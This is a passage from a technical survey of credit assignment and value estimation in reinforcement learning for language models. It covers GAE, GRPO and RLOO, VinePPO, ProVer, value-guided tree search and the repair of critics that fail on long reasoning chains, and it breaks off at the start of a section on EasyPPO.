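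Setting λ = 1 doesn't guarantee stability either. The first run by Qi and colleagues used λ = 1 with standard PPO, and its training reward collapsed, which they fixed by changing the clipping rule. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that returns grew exponentially from about step 100 in a PPO run with λ = 1 on four olympiad problems, while runs with λ below 1 on eight competition problems were stable. This comparison is weak evidence against λ = 1, because the runs also used different problems and training on only four problems is far from normal practice.

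In simulated control tasks, light bootstrapping performed about as well as none. Wei and colleagues scored policies from 0 to 1, and PPO with λ = 1 came within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. Those tasks had at most 200 actions. The benefit that Venkatraman and colleagues measured may appear only over thousands of tokens, where the critic has more noise to remove.

### Why noise grows with the horizon

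A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the attempt is. The gradient estimate still becomes noisier as attempts get longer, because it multiplies that reward by a sum with one term, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), for each action. The proof about baselines shows that each term averages zero, whatever came before it. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, so the average squared length of their sum equals the sum of their average squared lengths. If each term's average squared length is at most C, the total for H actions is at most CH. Since the reward never exceeds 1, the variance of the gradient estimate is also at most CH. The bound from Wei and colleagues described earlier follows this reasoning. If every step could earn its own reward, the total reward could also grow with H, and the corresponding bound would grow with H³.

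Most of those terms may belong to actions that made no difference. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2025) shows how to divide the variance of the final reward among the policy's choices. The *policy variance* of a state is the variance of the action value Q(s,a) over the actions the policy might take there. In text generation, only the choice of tokens is random, so the variance of the final reward is the sum of the policy variances of the states in an attempt, averaged over attempts.

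In the running example, the final reward has a variance of 0.25. The choice between A and B accounts for 0.09 of it, and the algebra after A accounts for 0.06. The remaining 0.10 comes from what happens after B or after the slip. Li calls a state with high policy variance a *critical fork*.

A related bound limits where such forks can occur. The advantage of an action can't exceed 1 − π(a | s) in size, so a token that the policy samples 99.9% of the time has an advantage between −0.001 and +0.001. There is therefore almost no credit to assign where the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token. Advantages can also be small where the probability is spread out, for example between two phrasings that lead to the same result.

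### The cost of waiting for a success

Li then asks how many attempts it takes to measure the advantage of a single step without a critic. In his model, an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. If each of 100 steps is right 90% of the time, the chance of success is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027, so one success takes about 38,000 attempts on average.

Measuring the value of the first step takes many more attempts. Getting that step right raises the chance of success by only about 0.000003. By Li's formula, the trainer needs about 3.4 million attempts that begin with the correct step before the standard error is as small as this advantage. When only ten steps remain, including the one being measured, about 160 attempts are enough. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps left. Sampling extra continuations from the middle of an attempt does not avoid this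 growth, because each continuation still has to get all of the later steps right.

Developers usually avoid problems that the policy almost never solves. Hu and colleagues removed problems with a pass rate of zero, and Prignano and colleagues favored those with a pass rate near 50%. This avoids exponential growth in the number of attempts needed, but the number can still be large. If a chain of 100 equally hard steps succeeds half the time, each step is right about 99.3% of the time. The same calculation then gives about 21,000 attempts for the first step, and this number grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Training can still progress with far fewer attempts, because an update combines weak evidence about many steps and doesn't need a precise estimate for any one of them.

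Bootstrapping can avoid long waits for success. In the chain, the value before a step is 0.9 times the value after a correct step, so a critic that has an accurate estimate of the later value can learn the earlier one from the outcomes of that one step. But it must first learn the values near the end. If every attempt starts from the prompt, no attempt earns any reward until one gets all 100 steps right, so the critic may need tens of thousands of attempts before it can learn anything about success. After that, it can reuse what it has learned, while a method without a critic needs the full number of attempts for each new estimate.

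When a language model acts as an agent, the tools and web pages it uses add randomness. One-step advantage estimates would then be noisy even with an exact critic, because an action's immediate result can be lucky or unlucky.

### Critics that predict the logarithm of value

Values near the start of Li's chain are too small for an ordinary critic to distinguish. Over the first ten steps, the chance of success nearly triples, but only from 0.000027 to 0.000076.

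Li proposes that the critic predict the logarithm of the value instead. Multiplying by 0.9 becomes adding log 0.9, so the log-value rises by the same 0.105 at every correct step:

| Correct steps so far | Value | Log-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000027 | −10.5 |
| 10 | 0.000076 | −9.5 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | −5.3 |
| 90 | 0.35 | −1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |

In this setting, the critic's error must be small relative to the value. An error of 0.05 in the log-value is an error of about 5% in the value, whether the value is large or small. Li's main prediction is that log-value critics will do best at long horizons.

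Li presents this as a prediction for others to test, and moving from the chain to a real training run raises several problems. The logarithm of zero is not finite, so a critic can't use the log of a failed attempt's reward as its target. It also can't average the log-values of the possible next states, because the average of logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. The network could instead output a log-value and be trained so that the exponential of that output matches the 0/1 results. A critic that outputs log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), would behave almost identically when the chance of success p is small.

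The chain also leaves out recovery from errors. In the running example, the slip lowers the value to 0.2, not 0, and a reasoning model that checks its work may recover much more often. If it does, the chance of success falls more slowly as the solution gets longer, and ordinary values may be large enough for a critic to distinguish. The log-value critic should help most on tasks where the policy rarely succeeds and a single error is fatal, such as an agent's task with an irreversible action.

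## Estimating value by sampling, and using it in search

A trainer can estimate value without a critic by having the policy finish a problem several times from the same point and averaging the rewards. This Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased, but it requires generating more text at every point where value is estimated. GRPO reduces the amount of generated text by sampling only from the prompt.

### Group averages

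GRPO samples K rollouts of a prompt, with rewards R₁ to R_K, and subtracts the average from each:

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each rollout with the average of the others:

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1)

If two of eight rollouts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, while RLOO gives them about +0.86 and −0.29. GRPO's average includes the rollout's own reward, which depends on the policy's actions, so it isn't strictly a baseline and the update is biased. Venkatraman and colleagues show that GRPO's advantage is always (K − 1)/K times RLOO's, where K is the number of rollouts, so the bias is harmless and changes only the size of the update.

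The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives more weight to prompts with lopsided results. A successful rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 when two of eight rollouts succeed, compared with 1 when four do.

The group average estimates only the value of the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training with 16 rollouts per question. If the policy succeeds half the time, an average of 16 has a standard error of √(0.25/16), or 0.125. Even an exact average would be a poor estimate of the value of later states. In the running example, the value is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.8 after A, and 0.2 after the slip. GRPO and RLOO use the same estimate throughout a rollout, so every token in it has the same advantage.

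The model learns as little from a group in which every rollout succeeds as from one in which every rollout fails. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of K rollouts has one of these outcomes with probability pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ. For groups of 16, this almost never happens at p = 0.5, but it happens about 44% of the time at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95. Groups also slow training because the trainer has to wait for the longest rollout in each one.

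### Credit from shared openings

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO gives more detailed credit than it seems to. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight begin with step A, worded identically, and three of them succeed. The other four begin with B, and one succeeds. The group's average reward is 0.5, so each success gets +0.5 and each failure gets −0.5.

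The tokens of A appear in three successes and one failure, so on average they get +0.25. The tokens of B get −0.25. This is the same as rewarding A with 0.75, the average reward of the rollouts that share it, and then subtracting the group average. The 0.75 is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value after A, and +0.25 is close to A's true advantage of +0.3.

Sullivan and Koller prove that this equivalence holds for any group, assuming that every token in the group has equal weight and that the trainer makes one update per batch. The proof shows how equal credit within each rollout can add up to different credit for different steps. It rearranges the terms of GRPO's own formula, so it doesn't show that GRPO uses any overlooked information.

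How much this helps depends on how much text the rollouts share. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six rollouts, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained rollouts with a shared opening. This is a weak test, because two rollouts need to share only their first token for the group to count. The shared portion did grow during training. But once two long rollouts differ by a token, they are treated as separate from then on, and every remaining token in each gets that rollout's single advantage.

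The paper also identifies what it considers a flaw. An opening that three rollouts share has three times the influence of one that appears once. Suppose those three rollouts score 1, 0 and 0, and three others score 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO discourages it three times over, even though the best rollout began that way. The proposed fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of rollouts that share it. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in GAE.)

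A model trained with λ-GRPO averaged 55.8% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 48.4% with GRPO. But the model scored 51.8% before training, so GRPO had made it worse. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the scores were 57.4% with λ-GRPO and 53.9% with GRPO. It's also debatable whether the extra influence is a flaw. In the ordinary policy gradient, common openings count for more because the policy uses them more often. Removing that weight may help the policy explore, but the average update no longer follows the gradient of the policy's success rate.

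### Sampling from every step

A language model can return to an earlier point and try again, which a robot usually can't do. The trainer feeds the unfinished text back in and samples a new ending. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses this resampling to replace PPO's critic.

At the end of each step, VinePPO samples K continuations from the current policy and averages their rewards to estimate the value at that point. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and all the tokens in the step share that advantage. On average, this is the credit a perfect critic would give at λ = 0. The policy does not train on the extra continuations.

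The researchers compared VinePPO, using nine continuations per step, with other methods on grade-school (GSM8K) and competition (MATH) problems. They tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, so the two differed only in how they estimated value.

| Model and test | GRPO | RLOO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6% | 44.5% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8% | 17.3% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
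| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4% | 36.8% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

VinePPO did best in all four settings. Even very rough estimates beat the critic. With a single continuation per step, every estimate is either 0 or 1, but the small model reached 19.9% on MATH. Three continuations raised this to 21.2%.

Because VinePPO had to generate the continuations, each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the small model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, and on MATH it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds for the larger one. It also saved memory by not using a critic, which together with its optimizer needed 112 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model.

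### How well the critic ranked steps

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critic. They sampled five possible next steps from a partial solution and measured the value after each one with 256 continuations. They checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best of the five, which random guessing would do 20% of the time. The critic did little better than that for most of training and improved only slightly, while VinePPO's estimates usually identified the best step.

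The same critic looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in the rewards. These findings are compatible because rewards vary a great deal between easy and hard problems, and a critic can predict most of that variation by judging how hard a problem is. Credit assignment depends on telling good steps from bad ones within a problem, which such a critic may be unable to do.

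The critic's errors also grew over the course of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank. The researchers suggest that the critic can partly rely on memory for early steps, which resemble its training text, but that later steps are more varied. Sampling gets easier toward the end because the outcome is more settled, with a value closer to 0 or 1, so most continuations agree.

The ranking test became the main evidence that critics fail at their intended purpose. It covered ordinary PPO critics on two small models, whose solutions were short by current standards. Later work on critics tries to show that better training can fix the problem.

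### The cost of sampling everywhere

VinePPO's approach requires generating a lot of text when the reasoning is long. Suppose a trainer samples 16 continuations at each of 20 points in an attempt, or 320 in total. If the points are evenly spaced, the average continuation is about half as long as a full attempt, so the continuations contain about as much text as 160 full attempts. For attempts of 10,000 tokens, the trainer would generate 1.6 million tokens to assign credit within one attempt. The same amount of text would be enough for ten GRPO groups of 16 attempts.

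The estimates would still be rough. Where the policy succeeds half the time, each estimate has a standard error of 0.125, and the difference between two neighboring estimates has a standard error of about 0.18. A step that raises the chance of success by 0.05 would be too small to detect reliably. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each point, or 4,000 per attempt.

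Training can tolerate a lot of this noise, as the results with one continuation show, because the errors average out over many attempts. A bigger problem is that most of the sampling is spent on steps that make little or no difference to the chance of success. In one of Kazemnejad and colleagues' examples, a model solved a problem about complex numbers in five steps. The second step, which expanded a product, raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 1.0, and the other four left it unchanged. Most steps in their wider sample also had advantages at or near zero.

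Sampling takes more work with agents, because the trainer has to restore the files, web pages or simulated rooms to their earlier state before each continuation and then run the agent's tools again.

### Sampling where a judge expects a difference

One remedy is to guess which steps matter and sample only around those. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents with a method called ProVer.

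ProVer starts from a GRPO group in which some attempts, but fewer than half, succeeded. A language-model judge reads one successful attempt in full. It can search the failed attempts for recurring difficulties, and it picks out a segment of at most four turns that seems to have avoided or solved them. The trainer then samples eight continuations from just before the segment and eight from just after it. If the continuations from after the segment succeed more often, the trainer adds the difference in success rate to the advantage of every token in the segment. Otherwise the attempt keeps its usual GRPO advantage.

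The judge therefore selects which segments to evaluate, and credit is calculated from the policy's own results. Picking an unimportant segment wastes 16 continuations, but the judge doesn't directly set the reward, so there is less room for reward hacking than with a step score.

Two small Qwen models were trained on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, which involves searching documents to answer questions. The table shows average scores across the three tasks.

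| Method | Source of finer credit | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with extra rollouts | None | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| GiGPO | States that recur within a group | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| SPO-chain | Continuations from fixed points | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| CriticSearch | A judge's verdict on each action | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | Continuations around one chosen segment | 59.4% | 64.4% |

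The second row used as many rollouts as ProVer did, so the improvement didn't come simply from more sampling. Choosing segments at random instead of with the judge, while still checking them with continuations, gave the larger model an average of 59.7%, slightly below plain GRPO. On SearchQA, random segments raised the measured success rate only 19.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the judge's choices. Using a more powerful judge did not help, giving an average of 62.4%.

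For the larger model, ProVer generated between 2% and 17% more text than GRPO, depending on the task. SPO-chain generated 78% more on ALFWorld. Time per training step rose from 3.4 to 3.7 minutes on ALFWorld and from 1.4 to 2.3 minutes on SearchQA.

ProVer's credit is somewhat biased because the method keeps only positive differences, although each measured difference is correct on average. Suppose a segment has no effect and the policy succeeds half the time both before and after it. With eight continuations on each side, the measured difference is still positive about 40% of the time, and the segment gets a bonus of about 0.10 on average. The judge reduces this problem by choosing segments more likely to have a real effect.

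Jung and colleagues measured how much their scores varied over repeated evaluations, which doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. ProVer also needs at least one success in the group, so it can't help with problems the policy always fails, where step labels have their clearest advantage.

### How tree search uses value

Value estimates can also help a model that has finished training. Instead of writing one solution from start to finish, the model can explore several unfinished solutions and spend more effort on the promising ones. A common method is Monte Carlo tree search, in which the prompt is the root of a tree and each branch adds a step. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, an early application to language models, describes the cycle that the search repeats. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) divides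 it into four phases:

1. Selection: follow branches down from the root, favoring those with high average rewards but also trying some that the search has rarely visited.
2. Expansion: add possible next steps at the end of that path.
3. Simulation: continue from a new step until the solution is complete.
4. Back-propagation: update the average reward of every step along the path.

Suppose the search has tried A four times with three successes and B twice with none, so their estimated action values are 0.75 and 0. The search selects A again, adds the algebra slip as a new step, and simulates a solution that turns out wrong. It then averages this final reward of 0 into the value of each step that led to it. The slip now has an average of 0, and the average for A falls to three successes in five, or 0.6. After many rounds, the search can choose its answer by starting at the root and repeatedly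 taking the step with the highest action value.

Simulation is slow, because the model has to continue each solution all the way to an answer. It also requires a way to score that answer, and a new problem usually has no reference answer to check against. A learned value model solves both problems by predicting the result from the unfinished solution. AlphaZero similarly used its network's estimate of a position instead of playing the game to the end.

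The x1 system from Besta and colleagues makes the same change in two stages. At first it has no value model, so it estimates each step's action value by averaging the results of complete simulations on problems with known answers. It then trains a value model on the results of these searches. After that, it alternates between using its models to build new trees and training both the policy and the value model on those trees.

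A search algorithm must choose which unfinished solution to continue. If several contain no mistakes, correctness scores can't separate them, but their values may differ.

A value model can help even when a program can check the result. *Reap* (2026) describes a tree search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers switched off the value model by setting all its predictions to zero. On the 193 problems the system solved both ways, proofs averaged 17.4 steps without the value model and were shorter with it. This shows that the value model guided the search toward more direct proofs, though the comparison leaves out any problems that only one version solved.

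### Value models and process reward models as guides

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared a value model with two PRMs as guides for long reasoning. They trained their 1.5-billion-parameter value model without having to divide the reasoning into steps.

To make the training data, they sampled 14 solutions to each of about 50,000 mathematics problems, using four models of different sizes. They cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model finish it once from each cut. Removing the problems with no successes left about 2.5 million examples from 45,000 problems. The value model learned to predict, at every token of a continuation, whether it would end in a right answer, end in a wrong one or reach the length limit.

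VinePPO needs several continuations from a point to estimate its value, while this approach uses one per point and relies on the network to average over similar points. It can also use a large dataset because the policy stays fixed, so the value model doesn't go out of date during the search.

The search is simpler than tree search. In each round, the model writes two alternative continuations of 4,096 tokens each for every surviving solution, and the search keeps the half with the highest predicted values. At the end, it chooses the answer by a vote over the finished solutions, each weighted by its predicted value.

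The table gives average accuracy on four high-school competitions from 2024 and 2025. Every method generated about as much text as 256 separate attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Scoring model | Weighted vote only | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained on pairs of solutions, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
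| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

An ordinary majority vote scored 39.7%. The value model therefore added 6 points, 2.5 from guiding the search and the rest from weighting the votes. Scoring took well under 1% of the computation, so the PRMs' larger size made little difference to the total.

These results favor the value model, but they don't show that value is a better guide than correctness. The value model trained on long solutions, many of them from the same model that it guided. Wang and colleagues suspect that the PRMs did badly because such long reasoning was unlike their training data. The Math-Shepherd PRM, whose labels also estimate value but for a different policy, did only slightly better than the Qwen PRM, which learned from a judge's verdicts on correctness. The reward model in the second row trained on the same collection of solutions as the value model and beat both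 PRMs. Suitable training data may therefore have mattered as much as what the scores meant.

Search's advantage over majority voting shrank as the same value model guided larger policies. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, search scored 56.4% and voting 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 61.0% and 59.6%. On AIME 2025, search with the 14-billion-parameter policy did worse than voting, scoring 59.6% against 67.0%. The larger models' reasoning was probably less like the value model's training data. A developer can train a new value model for each policy, but this adds to the cost.

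A further experiment kept the weighted vote but chose the surviving blocks at random. Accuracy fell, which confirms that the value model's comparisons between unfinished solutions were useful. Solutions averaged about 11,200 tokens, so the search made only about three rounds of choices. In tests with blocks as short as 16 tokens, finer-grained choices reduced accuracy. One likely reason is that two short blocks rarely differ much in value, so the value model's errors decide which one survives.

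The vote also protected against scoring errors. Search helped little when the final answer came from the single highest-scoring solution. Among hundreds of solutions, the model has probably overrated the one it scores highest, while a vote requires several solutions to reach the same answer.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned tree search

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried to improve the model by training it on the results of its own searches, as AlphaZero had done. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then used tree search with a pre-trained value model to find answers. They trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting solutions and repeated the process.

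Because text has far more possible continuations than chess, DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node. The search could then get stuck on a solution that looked better than its neighbors and miss better ones elsewhere. The value model was also hard to train. It guided every step, so its errors affected all the solutions that the policy and the next value model learned from, which made it hard to improve from one round to the next.

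Value-guided search avoids much of this difficulty because it makes a few choices between long blocks and doesn't train the policy on the results. Its success is consistent with DeepSeek's conclusion that tree search with a pre-trained value model can help at answer time, but that repeated self-improvement through search remains a significant challenge.

When the policy is strong, a value model may add little even at answer time. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem and 86.7% with majority voting. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so even a perfect choice among those finished attempts would have gained only about 3 points over the vote. A search could do better only by solving problems that all 64 attempts got wrong.

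Other researchers have since brought tree search back into training. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses it on problems whose answers a program can check. Each node adds 256 tokens, up to a total of 16,384, so a path can include about 64 decisions. In tests of steps from 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer steps produced trees that had fewer branches and were less likely to contain a correct solution. The best step length was a sixteenth of the block length that worked best for value-guided search.

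## How learned critics fail on long chains, and the repairs

Sampling continuations gives unbiased estimates of value, but each one requires generating new text. A critic needs only one pass over text the policy has already generated, but its estimates can be inaccurate. In VinePPO's ranking test, an ordinary critic was barely better than chance at picking the best of five next steps. Researchers have since traced failures like this to several faults and tested repairs for them.

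### How a critic is built and trained

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and a final layer turns these numbers into a probability for each possible next token. To build a critic, developers usually copy the model and replace the final layer with one that outputs a single number:

V(sₜ) = w · hₜ

Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t, and w is a list of learned weights. The trainer then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the final reward R, averaged over the T tokens of each rollout:

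L = (1/T) Σₜ (V(sₜ) − R)²

Every token in a rollout has the same target, 0 or 1. The critic can still learn values in between, as an outcome reward model does, because predicting the average result minimizes the average squared error.

A critic of this kind is as large as the policy. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a Linux terminal, sometimes for more than 300 turns. Its critic is a separate network of the same size, and the two alternate on the same chips. In each round the critic trains first, but the policy's advantages use the critic's predictions from before that update. Predictions made after the update would partly reflect the results of the rollouts they are meant to judge, so they would not be a valid baseline.

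### A poor starting point

Developers often initialize the critic from a trained reward model, because both networks convert text into a score. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* identifies this initialization as one cause of PPO's failure on long reasoning. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and it tends to give lower scores to responses cut off earlier. As a critic, it therefore predicts values that rise as the response goes on, even if the true chance of success hasn't changed.

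PPO counts each rise in predicted value as an advantage, and the measured advantages were higher for earlier tokens. The answer checker did not reward or penalize length, so the paper concludes that this bias shortened the responses. The remedy worked, but the explanation has a gap, because a bonus shared by every possible next token cancels out on average, as a baseline does.

That remedy is *value pretraining*. The trainer keeps the policy fixed, samples responses from it, and trains the critic on their final rewards until its error is low. The policy begins to learn only after that. The paper also separated the two uses of λ, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. Together the changes raised PPO's score on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0, and the paper reports that both were necessary.

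The policy's λ stayed at 0.95, so each advantage still depended mostly on the next 20 or so tokens. Much of the damage from the old settings must therefore have come through the critic's training. The paper argues that separate settings add no bias, but its proof covers the critic only as a baseline. At λ = 0.95 the policy's advantages also bootstrap from the critic, so the critic's errors can still bias the policy's updates.

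*VAPO* kept both changes and added length-adaptive λ. Starting from the open model Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, where ordinary PPO scored 5. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO and the best earlier method without a critic, scored about 10 points lower. Training took 5,000 updates, and none of several runs crashed.

Besides the critic repairs, VAPO borrowed two techniques from DAPO. It weighted all tokens in a batch equally, so that those in long responses did not count for less, and it let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Unlike DAPO, VAPO also trained the policy to imitate its own correct responses, so its lead over DAPO reflects this imitation as well as the critic.

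### Measuring how well a critic fits

Researchers often judge a critic by its *explained variance*:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Each variance is over all the tokens in a batch. Explained variance is 1 if the critic predicts every result perfectly and 0 if its prediction is constant. When λ = 1, R − V is the policy's advantage, so explained variance measures how much noise the critic removes from the advantages. A negative score means subtracting the critic's predictions adds noise.

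Yang and colleagues recorded an explained variance of −33.6 at the start of a run with an untrained critic. The variance of R − V was then 34.6 times the variance of the rewards, so the policy would have had less noisy advantages without a critic. Explained variance was negative at 30 of the 58 steps they logged. For their main run, they first trained a critic on a separate set of 14,601 tasks and kept its weights. That critic's explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

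A good critic mattered in this run because each task had only one attempt per batch, so there was no group average to use instead. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, from 49.4% to 64.0%. An earlier run with the untrained critic never improved on its starting model. But that run also used different tasks and a reward of 0 or 1, while the main run rewarded the number of tests the agent's work passed, so comparing the two can't show how much of the improvement came from preparing the critic.

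The switch in rewards also makes the two explained variances hard to compare. Half the tasks in the main run had four tests or fewer, while the largest had about 35. A critic could predict much of the variation in rewards from the task description, without judging the agent's actions. Ordinary PPO critics had the same weakness in the VinePPO experiments, where they explained most of the variance but ranked steps poorly.

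Better explained variance doesn't always help the policy. In preliminary tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's. Explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat.

Explained variance can also be misleading if the critic's targets include its own predictions. Qi and colleagues trained a critic on bootstrapped targets with λ = 0.99. Its explained variance quickly approached 1 because it was mostly predicting its own estimates, but the policy's training remained unstable. Explained variance is more informative when measured against the actual rewards.

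### Predictions that stay flat

A critic can estimate a problem's difficulty correctly but fail to track what happens during the solution. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this *value flattening* in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They then estimated the value at 19 points in each of 64 responses by sampling between 128 and 256 continuations from every point.

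The sampled values often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. This happened in both right and wrong responses and persisted as training went on. It also happened in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. With the same training settings, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

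Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss itself. Let v̄ be the average of the predictions vₜ in one rollout. Each error can be written as vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R). After squaring and averaging, the cross term disappears because the deviations from v̄ add up to zero, which leaves

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second term is the variance of the predictions within the rollout. Any variation increases the loss for that rollout, whether or not it is correct.

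In the failed attempt from the running example, the exact values at the start, after A and after the slip are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward is 0. A critic that predicts these values has an average squared error of (0.25 + 0.64 + 0.04)/3 = 0.31. Its average prediction is 0.5, so the first term is 0.25, and the variance adds the other 0.06. A critic that predicted 0.5 throughout would have an average squared error of only 0.25, so it would fit this attempt better than the exact critic.

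Averaged over all attempts that begin with A, the exact critic's loss is 0.15, lower than the flat critic's 0.25. When the algebra after A is right and the attempt succeeds, the exact critic predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and its loss is about 0.10. Exact values give the lowest average loss in general, because the true value of a state is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error there. So the variance term doesn't make flat predictions the best solution, and flattening must come from limited data and from how the network learns.

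Long reasoning makes both problems worse. Almost every partial solution appears only once in the training data, with a single result. Neighboring states differ by just one token, and Li and colleagues found that the hidden states and gradients at neighboring tokens were very similar. So a rollout of 5,000 tokens can push the critic thousands of times in nearly the same direction, toward that rollout's one result. In Li and colleagues' PPO run, the critic got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones while its predictions varied less within each response.

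### Training the critic on three tokens

Li and colleagues propose a repair called SP³O, which changes only the critic's loss in PPO. The critic still predicts a value at every token, but the loss counts only the predictions made 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response. For responses of at least 6,144 tokens, it also counts the one at 95%.

The squared error of the critic's predictions within responses, measured against the sampled values, fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests and on six tests of general reasoning, which the training did not cover.

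| Model and tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, general | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, general | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

SP³O had the best average in every row, but in mathematics it beat PPO by 8 points with the smaller model and only 2 with the larger. These runs used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline and could not change the average gradient. The benefit must have come from less gradient noise, or from PPO's clipping and repeated updates, which can let baseline errors change the policy updates.

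It is less clear why three tokens are enough. Training on 3, 4 or 8 tokens per response worked better than training on 16, 64 or all of them, which fits the idea that redundant updates do harm. But choosing the three tokens at random gave 36.6% on mathematics, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Three random tokens in a long response are usually far apart too, so redundant updates can't explain the low score.

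Covering the end of the response may matter more. Without the extra token at the 95% point, accuracy was 44.1% and 18.3% of responses were repetitive, up from 1.1% with it. Random placement would often leave the last part of a response without a training signal for the critic.

### Predictions outside the possible range

The reward in these tasks lies between 0 and 1, but an ordinary critic can output any number. In the stability test that Qi and colleagues ran on 1,460 solvable problems, the critic did predict impossible values, and training was unstable when the policy's advantages bootstrapped from them. They fixed this by passing the network's output z through a function that stays within the range of the reward:

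V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

For rewards between 0 and 1, an output of z = 0 maps to 0.5, and even a very large z maps to a value below 1. The training reward then approached 1.

Many implementations rescale advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, which caused a different problem. Once the policy solves nearly every problem, its advantages should be close to zero and the updates should shrink. But if the standard deviation is 0.01, dividing by it makes the values 100 times larger, and most of what it magnifies is noise. Subtracting the average can also reverse an advantage's sign, so that +0.1 becomes negative in a batch that averages +0.2. Keeping the raw advantages reduced overfitting to the small training set.

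Their method, BPCO, combines these two changes with λ = 1 for the critic's targets, length-adaptive λ for the policy and a different clipping rule. PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one with probability 0.9 can fall to 0.72. The new rule limits the absolute change in probability by the same amount for both tokens.

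In larger tests, every method used the new clipping rule. The rival critic also had the better targets and length-adaptive λ, so BPCO differed from it only in using bounded predictions and raw advantages. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 40,300 problems and responses of up to 24,000 tokens, BPCO did better than both that critic and a group-based method. BPCO sampled one response per problem, while the group method sampled 16 responses per problem on fewer problems, for the same total number of responses.

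Qi and colleagues also trained two models with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. BPCO beat the group method on the first and matched it on the second. The rival critic's test accuracy stopped improving after about 100 steps on the first model, so these two small changes can matter a lot even with the earlier repairs already in place.

### Unfinished responses and noisy rewards

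A response that reaches the length limit has no final answer, so its reward indicates little about the quality of the reasoning. Developers often leave such responses out of the policy update. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that also leaving them out of the critic's training changes what PPO optimizes.

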